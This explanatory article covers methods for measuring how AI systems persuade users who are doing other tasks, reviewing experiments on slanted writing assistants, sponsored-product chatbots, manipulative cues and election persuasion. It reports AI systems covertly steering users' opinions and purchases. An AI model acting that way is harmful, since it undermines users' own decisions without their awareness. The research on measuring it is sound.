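# How to measure AI persuasion of users who are doing something else

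## What is measured, and what it means to be doing something else

AI persuasion is a change in what people believe or choose that results from an AI system's text or speech. Research on it grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the experiments use a focused conversation, in which researchers assign participants to discuss the topic the AI is trying to persuade them about and give them nothing else to do. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for example, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most academic economists, and ChatGPT had instructions to change their minds.

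Ordinary use looks different. Suppose a teacher is drafting a letter to her school board about standardised tests. Her word processor suggests endings for her sentences, and these tend to be critical of the tests. She accepts some, deletes others, and finishes the letter a little more opposed to testing than when she began. Standardised testing was one of the issues in a writing-assistant experiment published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

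A driver might ask the voice assistant in her car to explain a measure on next week's ballot. She wants to make up her mind, so she wouldn't be surprised to be persuaded, but she is also watching the road and misses some of what the assistant says.

The teacher's case is incidental persuasion, in which an AI shifts a user's beliefs or choices while the user is using it for some other purpose. The driver's case is divided attention, in which the user is doing a second activity during the exchange with the AI. The two can occur separately or together.

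| | No second activity | A second activity at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| The user came to discuss the topic | Focused conversation | The driver asks about the ballot measure |
| The user came for something else | The teacher's letter | A driver asks where to eat, and the assistant steers her to a restaurant that pays for the mention |

Incidental persuasion differs from divided attention, though people often confuse them because both seem to involve a distracted user. The teacher need not be distracted. Her cognitive load, meaning the share of her limited working memory and attention that a task takes up, may be very high, but she has one activity, which includes the AI's suggestions, while the driver has two. Researchers therefore study the two situations with different designs. For incidental persuasion, they give people a real task and vary the slant of the AI that helps with it.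 For divided attention, they keep the AI's side of the exchange the same and add or remove the second activity. A result from one design doesn't carry over to the other, and some studies of divided attention involve no persuasion. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), for example, measured how heavily talking to Google's Gemini Live loads a driver.

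### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

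The distinction is clear in theory, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client about his body. The popular definition of manipulation as whatever bypasses reason doesn't solve this problem. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives counterexamples in both directions: peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason, while accepting someone's testimony involves little conscious reasoning but is hardly manipulation.

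The European Commission draws the line differently in its guidelines on banned AI practices. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), "lawful persuasion" may appeal to emotions as well as to reason, provided that it explains the system's objectives and functioning. On this account, whether persuasion is lawful depends heavily on disclosure, meaning a label, warning or notice that tells users about the AI's persuasive aim.

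The teacher's letter is a difficult case for all of these definitions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with. The assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw, so they could not weigh what it had left out, even though each acceptance looks like a reasoned judgement.

An average shift in opinion does not show whether honest evidence or a guilt trip produced it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two things separately. The first was how far participants' beliefs and behaviour moved, which they called persuasive efficacy because it cannot separate manipulation from honest persuasion. The second was how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative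 cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the effect, so the size of a shift cannot establish whether a system was manipulative.

Incidental persuasion, as defined above, requires an effect on a user who has another purpose, but nobody has to have planned that effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues), a survey of studies made public between January 2022 and October 2025, counts only intentional attempts to change someone's mind. That definition suits a campaign chatbot, but it would exclude the teacher's word processor if its slant were an accident of the training data. The possibility of accidental slant led Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) to test a writing assistant in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*.

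### What a study can record

A belief is something a person accepts as true, such as that test scores predict university grades. An attitude is a stance for or against something, such as disliking the tests. An intention is what the person says they will do. A choice is the option they pick from those on offer. Costly behaviour is action that takes money, time or effort, such as a donation.

The evidence suggests that even a large change in attitude need not lead to a change in behaviour, so an effect size means little unless its outcome is named. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, yet the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. Instructing the AI to supply information was relatively more effective at changing attitudes but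 had no such advantage for behaviour. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), moving a slanted summary from the middle of a results page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or support for policies.

Some measures also appear to cost participants more than they do. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, asked participants to divide 100 hypothetical euros between themselves and a charity, so the answers are closer to intentions than to behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues offered participants a chance to give up part of a promised bonus for a charity that did not exist. This is a reasonable test of costly behaviour because the participants believed they were paying. The most straightforward measure is a real donation, as in *AI out-persuades expert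 humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with an AI persuader than with a human one.

Researchers often also record whether users detect the steering and can say what it steers them towards. Detection is not a persuasion outcome, since a person can notice the steering and still go along with it. Researchers have to ask about it at the end, because asking people whether the assistant seemed biased would alert them to the possibility. Disclosure, by contrast, is something researchers add or leave out before the exchange begins.

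### Control conditions and effect sizes

If the teacher likes the tests less after writing her letter, the assistant may not be the cause. Writing an argument can change a person's mind without any help, and answers drift when people are asked the same question twice. A comparison between people who do and don't use a slanted assistant wouldn't isolate its effect either, since the users may have chosen it because they already agreed with it. With random assignment, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and any drift occurs in both.

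The measured effect depends on whether the comparison group, called the control condition, encounters no AI, a neutral AI or another medium. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 24.4% of people who read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, against 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early language model, and about 47% of those who read real human-written propaganda. The effect of the GPT-3 article is about 19 percentage points compared with reading nothing, and about minus 4 compared with reading the human-written propaganda.

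In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the comparison measures what the AI adds to an already one-sided text. In the experiment on economic questions, the control group also talked to ChatGPT but saw a blank screen where other groups saw a warning about bias in the model. That comparison measures the effect of the warning, not how persuasive ChatGPT was. Carrillo and colleagues had all 770 participants talk to an AI once a week for four weeks. They could compare kinds of people and kinds of model, but without a group that had no conversations, they could not measure the effect of the conversations themselves. For incidental persuasion, the most informative control is usually a neutral AI that helps with the same task, because working with any assistant changes how people write and search.

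Researchers report the result in one of three forms. M is a group's average on a scale, p is the share of a group that did something, and T and C stand for the treatment and control groups.

Difference in means = M_T − M_C

Standardised effect, d = (M_T − M_C) / SD

Difference in percentage points (pp) = 100 × (p_T − p_C)

SD is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Researchers usually pool it across the two groups.

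An invented example shows all three. Two thousand people write a short letter about whether their city should charge cars to enter the centre. Half of them, chosen at random, get an assistant that favours the charge, and the other 1,000 get a neutral one. Afterwards, everyone rates the charge from 0 to 100. The average is 56 in the first group and 52 in the second, so the difference in means is 4 points. The SD is 25, so the standardised effect is 4 / 25 = 0.16. Everyone can then sign a petition for the charge. In the first group 300 people sign it (30%), and in the second 240 do (24%), a difference of 6 pp.

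Each form can mislead. The same 4 points would give a standardised effect of 0.40 if the SD were 10, which might happen just because the researchers recruited people who mostly agreed with one another. The 6 pp is also a relative increase of 25%, which sounds larger but describes the same 60 signatures. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds ratio for the petition is (0.30/0.70) / (0.24/0.76), or about 1.36, which does not mean that 36% more people signed.

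The estimate is also less certain with fewer people. With 1,000 in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 4 points runs from about 1.8 to 6.2. With 100 in each, it would run from about −3 to 11, and the researchers could not rule out that the assistant had no effect.

### Assigned and exposed

Some users who are given a persuasive assistant never see its persuasive content. Exposure means whether, how often and for how long that content reached a user. Researchers can more or less guarantee exposure in a focused conversation; for example, Akbulut and colleagues required at least five rounds of messages. But a fast typist using a writing assistant may finish her letter before any suggestion appears.

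The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a condition, including people who never saw the persuasive content. In the invented example, it is 4 points. Suppose only 500 of the 1,000 people with the slanted assistant paused long enough to see its suggestions. If the assistant had no effect on the other 500, and nobody in the control group saw slanted text, the whole effect came from half the group, so the average effect on that half is 4 / 0.5 = 8 points.

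Comparing the 500 exposed people with everyone else would be misleading, because pausing was not random. Suppose that people who pause are less keen on the charge and would have averaged 47 with a neutral assistant, while fast typists average 57 with either assistant, which gives the control group its average of 52. The slanted assistant lifts the pausers by 8 points, to 55. But that is only 3 points above the control group, and it is 2 points below the fast typists in their own group, which would make it look as though the assistant had reduced their support.

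The same problem can arise after the persuasion has happened. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also reports that the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pp higher with the AI. But the AI changed who gave, so the two groups of donors were no longer random samples of the same population. The figure describes the donors correctly, but it isn't a clean estimate of the AI's effect on how much a given person donates.

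The effect on the exposed measures how strong the slanted text is, while the intention-to-treat effect measures what happens to public opinion when a company ships the assistant to every user. The two can differ widely. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots persuade voters about as well as video advertisements per person, but that paying voters to engage with a chatbot costs so much that it limits the method's reach. People don't have to be paid to engage with an AI they already use for other things, though it may persuade them very little each time.

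### A target within the task, or beside it

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants picked an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When they instructed a chatbot to push those titles, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top. This is still incidental persuasion, since people came to find a book they would like, not to hear a sales pitch. But the AI was steering the same decision that the user had come to make.

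The teacher's assistant is meant to change her view of testing as well as help her finish a letter. She can finish the letter without changing her view.

Effects are likely to be larger when the target is within the task. The reader has asked for a recommendation and must choose some book, and she probably has no settled opinion of a novel she has just heard of, whereas many people have a settled opinion on the death penalty. Measurement also differs. The book choice is itself the outcome, with a known chance rate of 20%, but a shift in the teacher's attitude can be detected only by asking her about it, and only if it lasts until then.

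Whether users are "doing something else" is a matter of degree. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, then surveyed their attitudes to social media. Those writers had to take some position to write, so the attitude being measured was much closer to their task than a political aside in a recipe would be. Still, the 39-point gap in book choices can't be applied to opinions on public policy, because the outcome and control condition are different and the readers choosing books had asked for help with the decision the AI was steering.

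## What distraction does to persuasion: theory and experiments before chatbots

Distraction can weaken persuasion when it makes people miss the argument, and strengthen it when they would otherwise have counterargued, or thought of objections as they listened. If a voice assistant is making a case about a ballot measure to a driver, watching the road makes it harder for her to take in the case and to think of what is wrong with it.

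Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby started the debate in 1964 with an experiment that Stiff and Mongeau (2016) describe in the textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*. Some college students watched a film of a professor denouncing college fraternities. Others heard the same speech while watching *Day of the Painter*, an amusing, unrelated short film. The speech had more effect on the second group. Festinger and Maccoby had predicted this because they thought the amusing film would keep students from arguing back in their heads.

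But the two groups differed in more than attention. Only one could see the professor, and a film that people enjoy may put them in a mood to agree. Osterhouse and Brock (1970) used flashing lights instead, which are not very enjoyable, and still found that distracted listeners produced fewer counterarguments and changed their minds more when the message went against their views. However, Stiff and Mongeau also cite two experiments from 1968, by Haaland and Venkatesan and by Vohs and Garrett, in which distracted people remembered and accepted less of the message.

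### Reception and yielding

William McGuire's account of attitude change, which he developed in the late 1960s, can accommodate both results. On this account, a message persuades someone only if the person receives it, which means attending to it and understanding it, and then yields to it, which means accepting what it says. The probability of persuasion is a product:

P(persuasion) = P(reception) × P(yielding | reception)

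The last term is the probability that someone accepts the message given that they have understood it. McGuire used the formula largely to explain the effects of traits such as intelligence, which helps people both understand a message and resist it. Distraction does the reverse, lowering reception and, by suppressing counterarguments, raising yielding.

Suppose a voice assistant argues for a new road toll. The numbers here are invented.

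| Message and audience | Attention | Reception | Yielding, if received | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line argument, committed opponents | Full | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |
| One-line argument, committed opponents | Driving | 0.70 | 0.40 | 28% |
| Argument in several steps, undecided listeners | Full | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Argument in several steps, undecided listeners | Driving | 0.40 | 0.60 | 24% |

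The opponents can follow a one-line argument fairly well while driving, but they think of far fewer of their usual objections, so persuasion rises by 10 percentage points. The undecided listeners have few objections to begin with. Driving halves their understanding and makes them only slightly more willing to agree, so persuasion falls by 16 points.

Distraction can also help only up to a limit, because the share of listeners persuaded can't exceed the share who received the message. Among the undecided listeners, reception falls to 40%, the same share that the argument persuaded under full attention. Even if everyone who understood the argument while driving had accepted it, distraction would not have increased the share persuaded.

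The amount of distraction matters too. If heavy traffic lowers the opponents' reception to 0.30 and raises their yielding to 0.50, the one-line argument persuades 15% of them, less than under full attention. So with the same message and audience, a little distraction may help a persuader while a lot may hurt.

McGuire's formula can explain any result after the fact. If distraction raises persuasion, researchers can say it increased yielding more than it reduced reception, and if persuasion falls, they can say the opposite. Testing the formula requires measuring comprehension and counterarguing separately from attitudes, which many of the early experiments did not do. Stiff and Mongeau note that most distraction studies measure only counterarguments, if they measure people's thoughts at all.

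### Strong and weak arguments

The formula also has no term for argument quality. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave it a central place in their elaboration likelihood model, which they set out at length in 1986. Elaboration is their word for thinking an argument through, for instance by comparing it with what one already knows. People do more of it when they are motivated, usually because the issue affects them, and when they are able to, which requires some knowledge and freedom from distraction. Their attitudes then depend mostly on their own thoughts about the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. When motivation or ability is low, people take the peripheral route, relying more on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

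Distraction reduces people's ability to think about a message, and its effect on persuasion depends on which thoughts it prevents. Attentive people tend to think of further reasons to agree with a strong argument and to notice what is wrong with a weak one, so distraction should make strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive.

Petty had already tested this with Gary Wells and Timothy Brock in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to either strong or weak arguments for raising tuition at their university. As they listened, they had to record where Xs appeared on a screen, and the researchers varied how often the Xs appeared. More frequent Xs made the strong arguments less persuasive and the weak arguments more persuasive.

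This design improves on the one that used an amusing film. The distracting task was the same for both versions of the message, so a good mood can't account for effects that ran in opposite directions. If the researchers had tested a single message that mixed strong and weak arguments, the two effects might have cancelled out on average, and distraction would have appeared not to matter.

One weakness is that Petty and Cacioppo count an argument as strong if, in pretests, it mostly prompts favourable thoughts in people who are paying attention. Part of the prediction is therefore built into the definition, and the model doesn't explain what makes an argument strong. But the prediction that distraction narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments could have turned out false.

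### Believing things while busy

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert, Krull and Malone ask whether understanding a claim already involves believing it. They credit Descartes with the view that people first understand a claim and then judge it true or false, and Spinoza with the view that people accept whatever they understand and need a further step to reject it. Both views predict the same conclusion when people have time to finish evaluating a claim. If people are interrupted, Spinoza's view predicts that they will be left believing false claims, while Descartes' view predicts no such bias.

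To test this, the researchers taught 35 students nonsense words and told them the words were Hopi. Each student read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of which were followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Interruption made little difference to how often students correctly identified true statements in a later test (55% without it, 58% with it), but it reduced correct identification of false statements from 55% to 35%.

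Students did not simply guess "true" when unsure. Of the test statements they had never seen, they called 8% false and only 3% true. The evidence is thin, though. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the 35% is based on about 70 answers. The share of false statements that students misremembered as true rose from 21% to 33%, but this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). The experiment also measured memory for a label on a nonsense word, which is quite different from persuasion.

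*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, describes an experiment in which participants read crime reports containing statements labelled as false, then recommended prison sentences. Some also had to search for the digit 5 in strings of numbers that moved past as they read. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, these distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the statements made it sound worse. The averages for readers who didn't have to search were 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. A third experiment replaced the digit search with time pressure and asked participants how much they liked a student. Participants again believed the false information.

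Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that if you learn that a twyrin is not a doctor, you still don't know what a twyrin is. All you can remember is the claim and the label "false", and an interruption can easily make you forget the label. But if you learn that someone does not own a television, you can infer something about that person. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students both kinds of statement about people in photographs. Interruption made the students misremember false statements as true only when they could infer nothing about the person from the statement being false.

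In their other experiment, 16 students read a statement and then had to recognise words quickly. They recognised words implied by the statement faster when they had been told it was true than when they had been told it was false or had not yet been told either. If understanding meant believing, an unlabelled statement should have had the same effect as one labelled true.

In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. Participants mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's account, in which people initially accept every statement. *Plausibility matters*, a later preregistered replication, challenges his account in the same way.

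The Spinozan view still has defenders. The philosopher Mandelbaum argues in *Thinking is Believing* that we can't withhold assent from any proposition we consider. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that busy people can remember a claim without remembering that it is false, at least when knowing it is false gives them no other information to remember.

### Memory and attitudes across many studies

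Buller's 1986 meta-analysis pooled the results of 38 studies of distraction. Distractions unrelated to the speaker generally reduced attitude change, apparently because people understood less of the message, but the effect was moderate at best. Buller found little support for the idea that distraction works by suppressing counterarguments, though he suspected that the studies had measured counterarguing too poorly to test the idea fairly.

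This average doesn't refute the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts different effects for strong and weak arguments. If most of the studies used strong arguments, both theories would predict a reduction. Stiff and Mongeau add that a distraction has to be substantial before it reduces comprehension enough to matter.

Buller separately analyzed distractions that draw attention to the speaker, such as standing too close or using intense language. These were associated with more attitude change when the speaker was credible (an average correlation of 0.15) and less when the speaker was not (−0.10), and had almost no relation to recall or counterarguing. Both correlations are small, but they suggest that an assistant's odd voice or manner distracts users in a different way from traffic.

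More recent meta-analyses deal with media multitasking, such as browsing the internet with the television on. *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* (Jeong and Hwang, 2016) reviewed 49 studies and found that multitasking worsened cognitive outcomes, such as memory and comprehension, but had positive effects on attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis into Multiscreening and Advertising Effectiveness* (Segijn and Eisend, 2019) examined people who use another screen while watching television. It also found worse cognitive outcomes, but no overall effect on affective outcomes, such as how much people like a brand.

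All three reviews report that distraction harms memory or comprehension, but for attitudes one reports a decrease, one an increase and one no change. Differences in the types of message studied may explain some of the disagreement about attitudes. People can come to like a brand without following an argument, so poor comprehension may weaken an advert less than a speech. Opposing effects may also cancel out. Segijn and Eisend identify attention, enjoyment and resistance as the mechanisms, and a viewer using a phone may find it harder both to notice an advert and to resist it. A memory test can't replace a measure of attitudes, since someone who has forgotten what an advert claimed may still like the product more because of it.

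Jeong and Hwang also found that multitasking harmed cognitive outcomes more when people had less control over the media, or when the tasks were unrelated or physically far apart. The finding on relatedness is less certain than the others, because experiments that varied relatedness have mostly found no direct effect.

### What carries over to a chatbot

These studies are most relevant to divided attention. None tested whether the load of a single task, such as the teacher's letter, makes people easier to persuade.

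The safest prediction is that the driver will remember less of what the assistant told her. Whether she is also less persuaded should depend on the quality of its arguments. A study that tests only one set of arguments could find that distraction increases persuasion, reduces it, or has no effect, so it would be better to test strong and weak arguments under the same distraction.

Supplying information appears to be one of the main ways AI changes attitudes in focused conversations, but the theories differ on how well replies packed with facts would persuade distracted users. McGuire's theory predicts that the advantage of such replies should shrink, because a distracted user can't take in all the facts. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the number of facts can itself serve as a cue, so a user who is too busy to check them may be impressed anyway. Researchers could test which prediction holds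 by varying both the number of facts and their relevance while users are distracted.

Gilbert's experiments suggest that distraction may also make labels less effective. A driver might remember which restaurant the assistant recommended but forget that it called the recommendation sponsored. Hasson and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, though, because the word "sponsored" is informative in itself. It tells the driver that somebody paid for the mention.

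A chatbot also differs from a recorded speech in that it replies, which could change these predictions. A user who missed a step can ask for it again, restoring some of the reception lost to distraction. Counterarguing may also work differently. In the older experiments, listeners kept their objections to themselves, and those objections protected them from the message. If a user types an objection to a chatbot, the chatbot can answer it. Distraction may then leave the user with fewer objections but also give the AI fewer chances to rebut them, so the net effect is unclear.

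Someone who is cooking can also leave a text chatbot's reply on the screen until they're free to read it, whereas Festinger and Maccoby's professor kept talking whether or not the students were listening. Jeong and Hwang's finding about control suggests that being able to wait should protect comprehension. Voice assistants give users less control than text but more than the professor's speech did, since a driver can ask for a repeat but can't glance back at a sentence. Delays may also affect persuasion in other ways. Stiff and Mongeau describe five studies by Kupor and Tormala (2015) in which interruptions, including a pause that looked like a video loading, made people's thoughts about a message more favourable and strengthened their intentions to act on it.

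Talking to a chatbot can itself be tiring, even when the user is doing nothing else. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make decisions through a chatbot after either an easy or a demanding dialogue. The easy one asked yes-or-no questions about topics such as musical tastes. The demanding one asked people to compare artists whose fees and ratings were defined in terms of one another, and to remember the details. After the harder dialogue, people reported more mental demand and some of their biases grew stronger. The wording of the options influenced them more, and they more strongly preferred whichever option was presented as the status quo. The chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but the result suggests that a chatbot's earlier messages can affect how people handle later ones.

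Finally, people choose to consult a chatbot, whereas the students in these experiments heard whatever the researchers played. Someone who asks a question probably wants the answer, and so has more motivation to think about it than a student listening to a speech. She may also already trust the assistant, which would make its apparent expertise a stronger cue when she is too busy to evaluate what it tells her. Users can also choose when to ask. If drivers save their difficult questions for red lights, distracted and undistracted exchanges will differ in content as well as attention, so comparing them in ordinary usage records would not isolate the effect of distraction.

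## Experiments with full attention, and how AI compares with other media

Experiments in which participants give a conversation their full attention provide a reference point for users who are busy with something else. AI could persuade distracted users more than these experiments show, because distraction can make weak arguments more persuasive.

### The standard design

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with UK adults, covering 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses. All three used the same procedure.

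Participants passed a short writing test and learned from a consent form that they might talk to an AI. Each then received a randomly chosen political issue, rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box.

Participants were then randomly assigned a second time. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. In two of the experiments, another group read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. For those who talked to a model, the model and its strategy were also assigned at random. There were eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts.

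The conversations ran for two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and one reply. Participants then rated the same statements again. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked participants to rate them a month later.

The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for the first ratings. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise. People who start at 80 mostly finish somewhere near 80, and that part of the variation has nothing to do with the AI. If r is the correlation between first and final ratings, the adjustment leaves

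Remaining SD = SD × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.8, the SD falls to 60% of its original size. In the invented example of the city considering a charge on cars, this would narrow the 95% confidence interval around the 4-point effect from 1.8–6.2 to about 2.7–5.3 without adding participants.

A first rating also has drawbacks. It tells participants what the study is about, and someone who has just explained a view in writing may defend it harder. This matters little in a focused conversation, where the topic is obvious anyway. But asking the teacher about standardised tests just before she drafts her letter would draw her attention to a topic researchers want to keep in the background.

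### A conversation against a single message

In the average condition, talking to the AI moved people 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale towards its position. Papers in this field often call these percentage points, but the figure is the change in the average rating, not the share of people who changed sides. Among participants who initially disagreed with the AI's position, the average shift was 15.2 points. A study that recruits only opponents will therefore tend to report a larger effect than one that recruits everybody, even with the same AI.

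GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive. The message alone therefore had about two-thirds or more of the effect of a conversation, though most people can read 200 words in about a minute and the conversations averaged nine. A large part of the effect doesn't seem to need a long exchange, though it may well depend on people reading the message properly.

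Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this question were smaller than theirs. A gap of three points is easy to miss in a small experiment, so the two results may not conflict.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This is a substantial share for a single conversation of a few minutes, but the effect measured on the day was more than twice as large as the lasting one.

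The experiments also tested what makes an AI persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. The effect was 8.3 points when the model was given a basic instruction to be persuasive, and 10.6 when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times the computing power. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that an effect size measured with one version of a model will hold for the next version with the same name.

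### The election experiments

Opinions about presidential candidates are presumably harder to shift than opinions about an unfamiliar policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

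The US experiment involved more than 2,300 people. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. David Rand, a co-author of the paper, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

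Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 pp more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump model, who were in turn 2.2 pp more likely to choose Trump. The gaps were larger in Canada (8.4 pp for Mark Carney and 9.8 pp for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 pp for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 pp for Karol Nawrocki).

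These gaps are hard to interpret because the comparison group also talked to a persuasive AI, which argued for the rival candidate. If one model raises a candidate's support from 50% to 52% and the rival model lowers it from 50% to 49%, the gap is 3 pp, although neither model changed support by more than 2 pp. The changes from before to after the conversation are smaller than the gaps. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 pp among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, and support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 pp among Canadians who talked to the pro-Poilievre model. But those changes may include some drift, so it is hard to estimate one model's effect, compared with no political conversation, from either the gaps or the changes.

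About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result for policy issues.

Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would recur in real political settings, according to a press release from Nature Asia. Knowing this could have made them either harder or easier to persuade. People who expect persuasion may be on guard, so an assistant that slips its opinion into a letter could have more effect per sentence. But people who expect a political discussion also read what the AI says about politics, which someone focused on a letter may not.

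### Campaign videos and human experts

According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments and found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, although AI was worse at changing intentions. The meta-analysis is too old to include the models used in the experiments described here.

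Some newer comparisons take one of the two effects they compare from another study. *The Doctor Will See You Now*, for instance, puts the pro-Harris effect at about four times that of adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that the participants and settings differed, so the effect of the adverts may not transfer.

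An August 2025 experiment randomly assigned Americans to watch a non-political video, watch a 30–60 second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or discuss the policy with one of four chatbots. The tuition video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

The experiment also covered a second issue, a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues therefore used an estimate of the video's effect from their own earlier study, which had a nearly identical setting. Reweighting that estimate to match the new participants lowered it from 9.7 to 5.9 pp, compared with 13.6 pp for the chatbots. The immigration result is stronger evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups.

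*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes live contests between AI and several kinds of people. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

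AI was more persuasive on average than any of these groups. The debaters, the strongest group in the first experiment, moved people 4.6 points less than AI did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them how well each conversation had gone and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and was still 4.1 points smaller than AI's.

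The table gives the main comparisons. In every row except the first, the comparator's effect is measured against the control condition.

| Comparator | Control condition | Outcome | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word static text by the same model | None: text and conversation compared directly | Attitude to a policy, 0–100 | Conversation ahead by 2.9 points (GPT-4o) and 3.6 points (GPT-4.5) | Hackenburg and colleagues |
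| Campaign video on immigration | Non-political video | Share supporting in-state tuition | Video +13.5 pp, AI +20.3 pp | Chen and colleagues |
| Campaign video on the minimum wage, from an earlier study | Non-political video or blank page | Share opposing a $15 minimum | Video +5.9 pp, AI +13.6 pp | Chen and colleagues |
| Champion debaters | Non-political chat with AI | Attitude to a policy, 0–100 | Debaters +8.3 points, AI ahead by 4.6 | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* |
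| Professional canvassers | Non-political chat with AI | Attitude to a policy, 0–100 | Canvassers +6.9 points, AI ahead by 5.9 | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* |
| Professional canvassers | Non-political chat with AI | Percentage of a £1 bonus given to charity | Canvassers +6.6 pp, AI +21.3 pp | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* |

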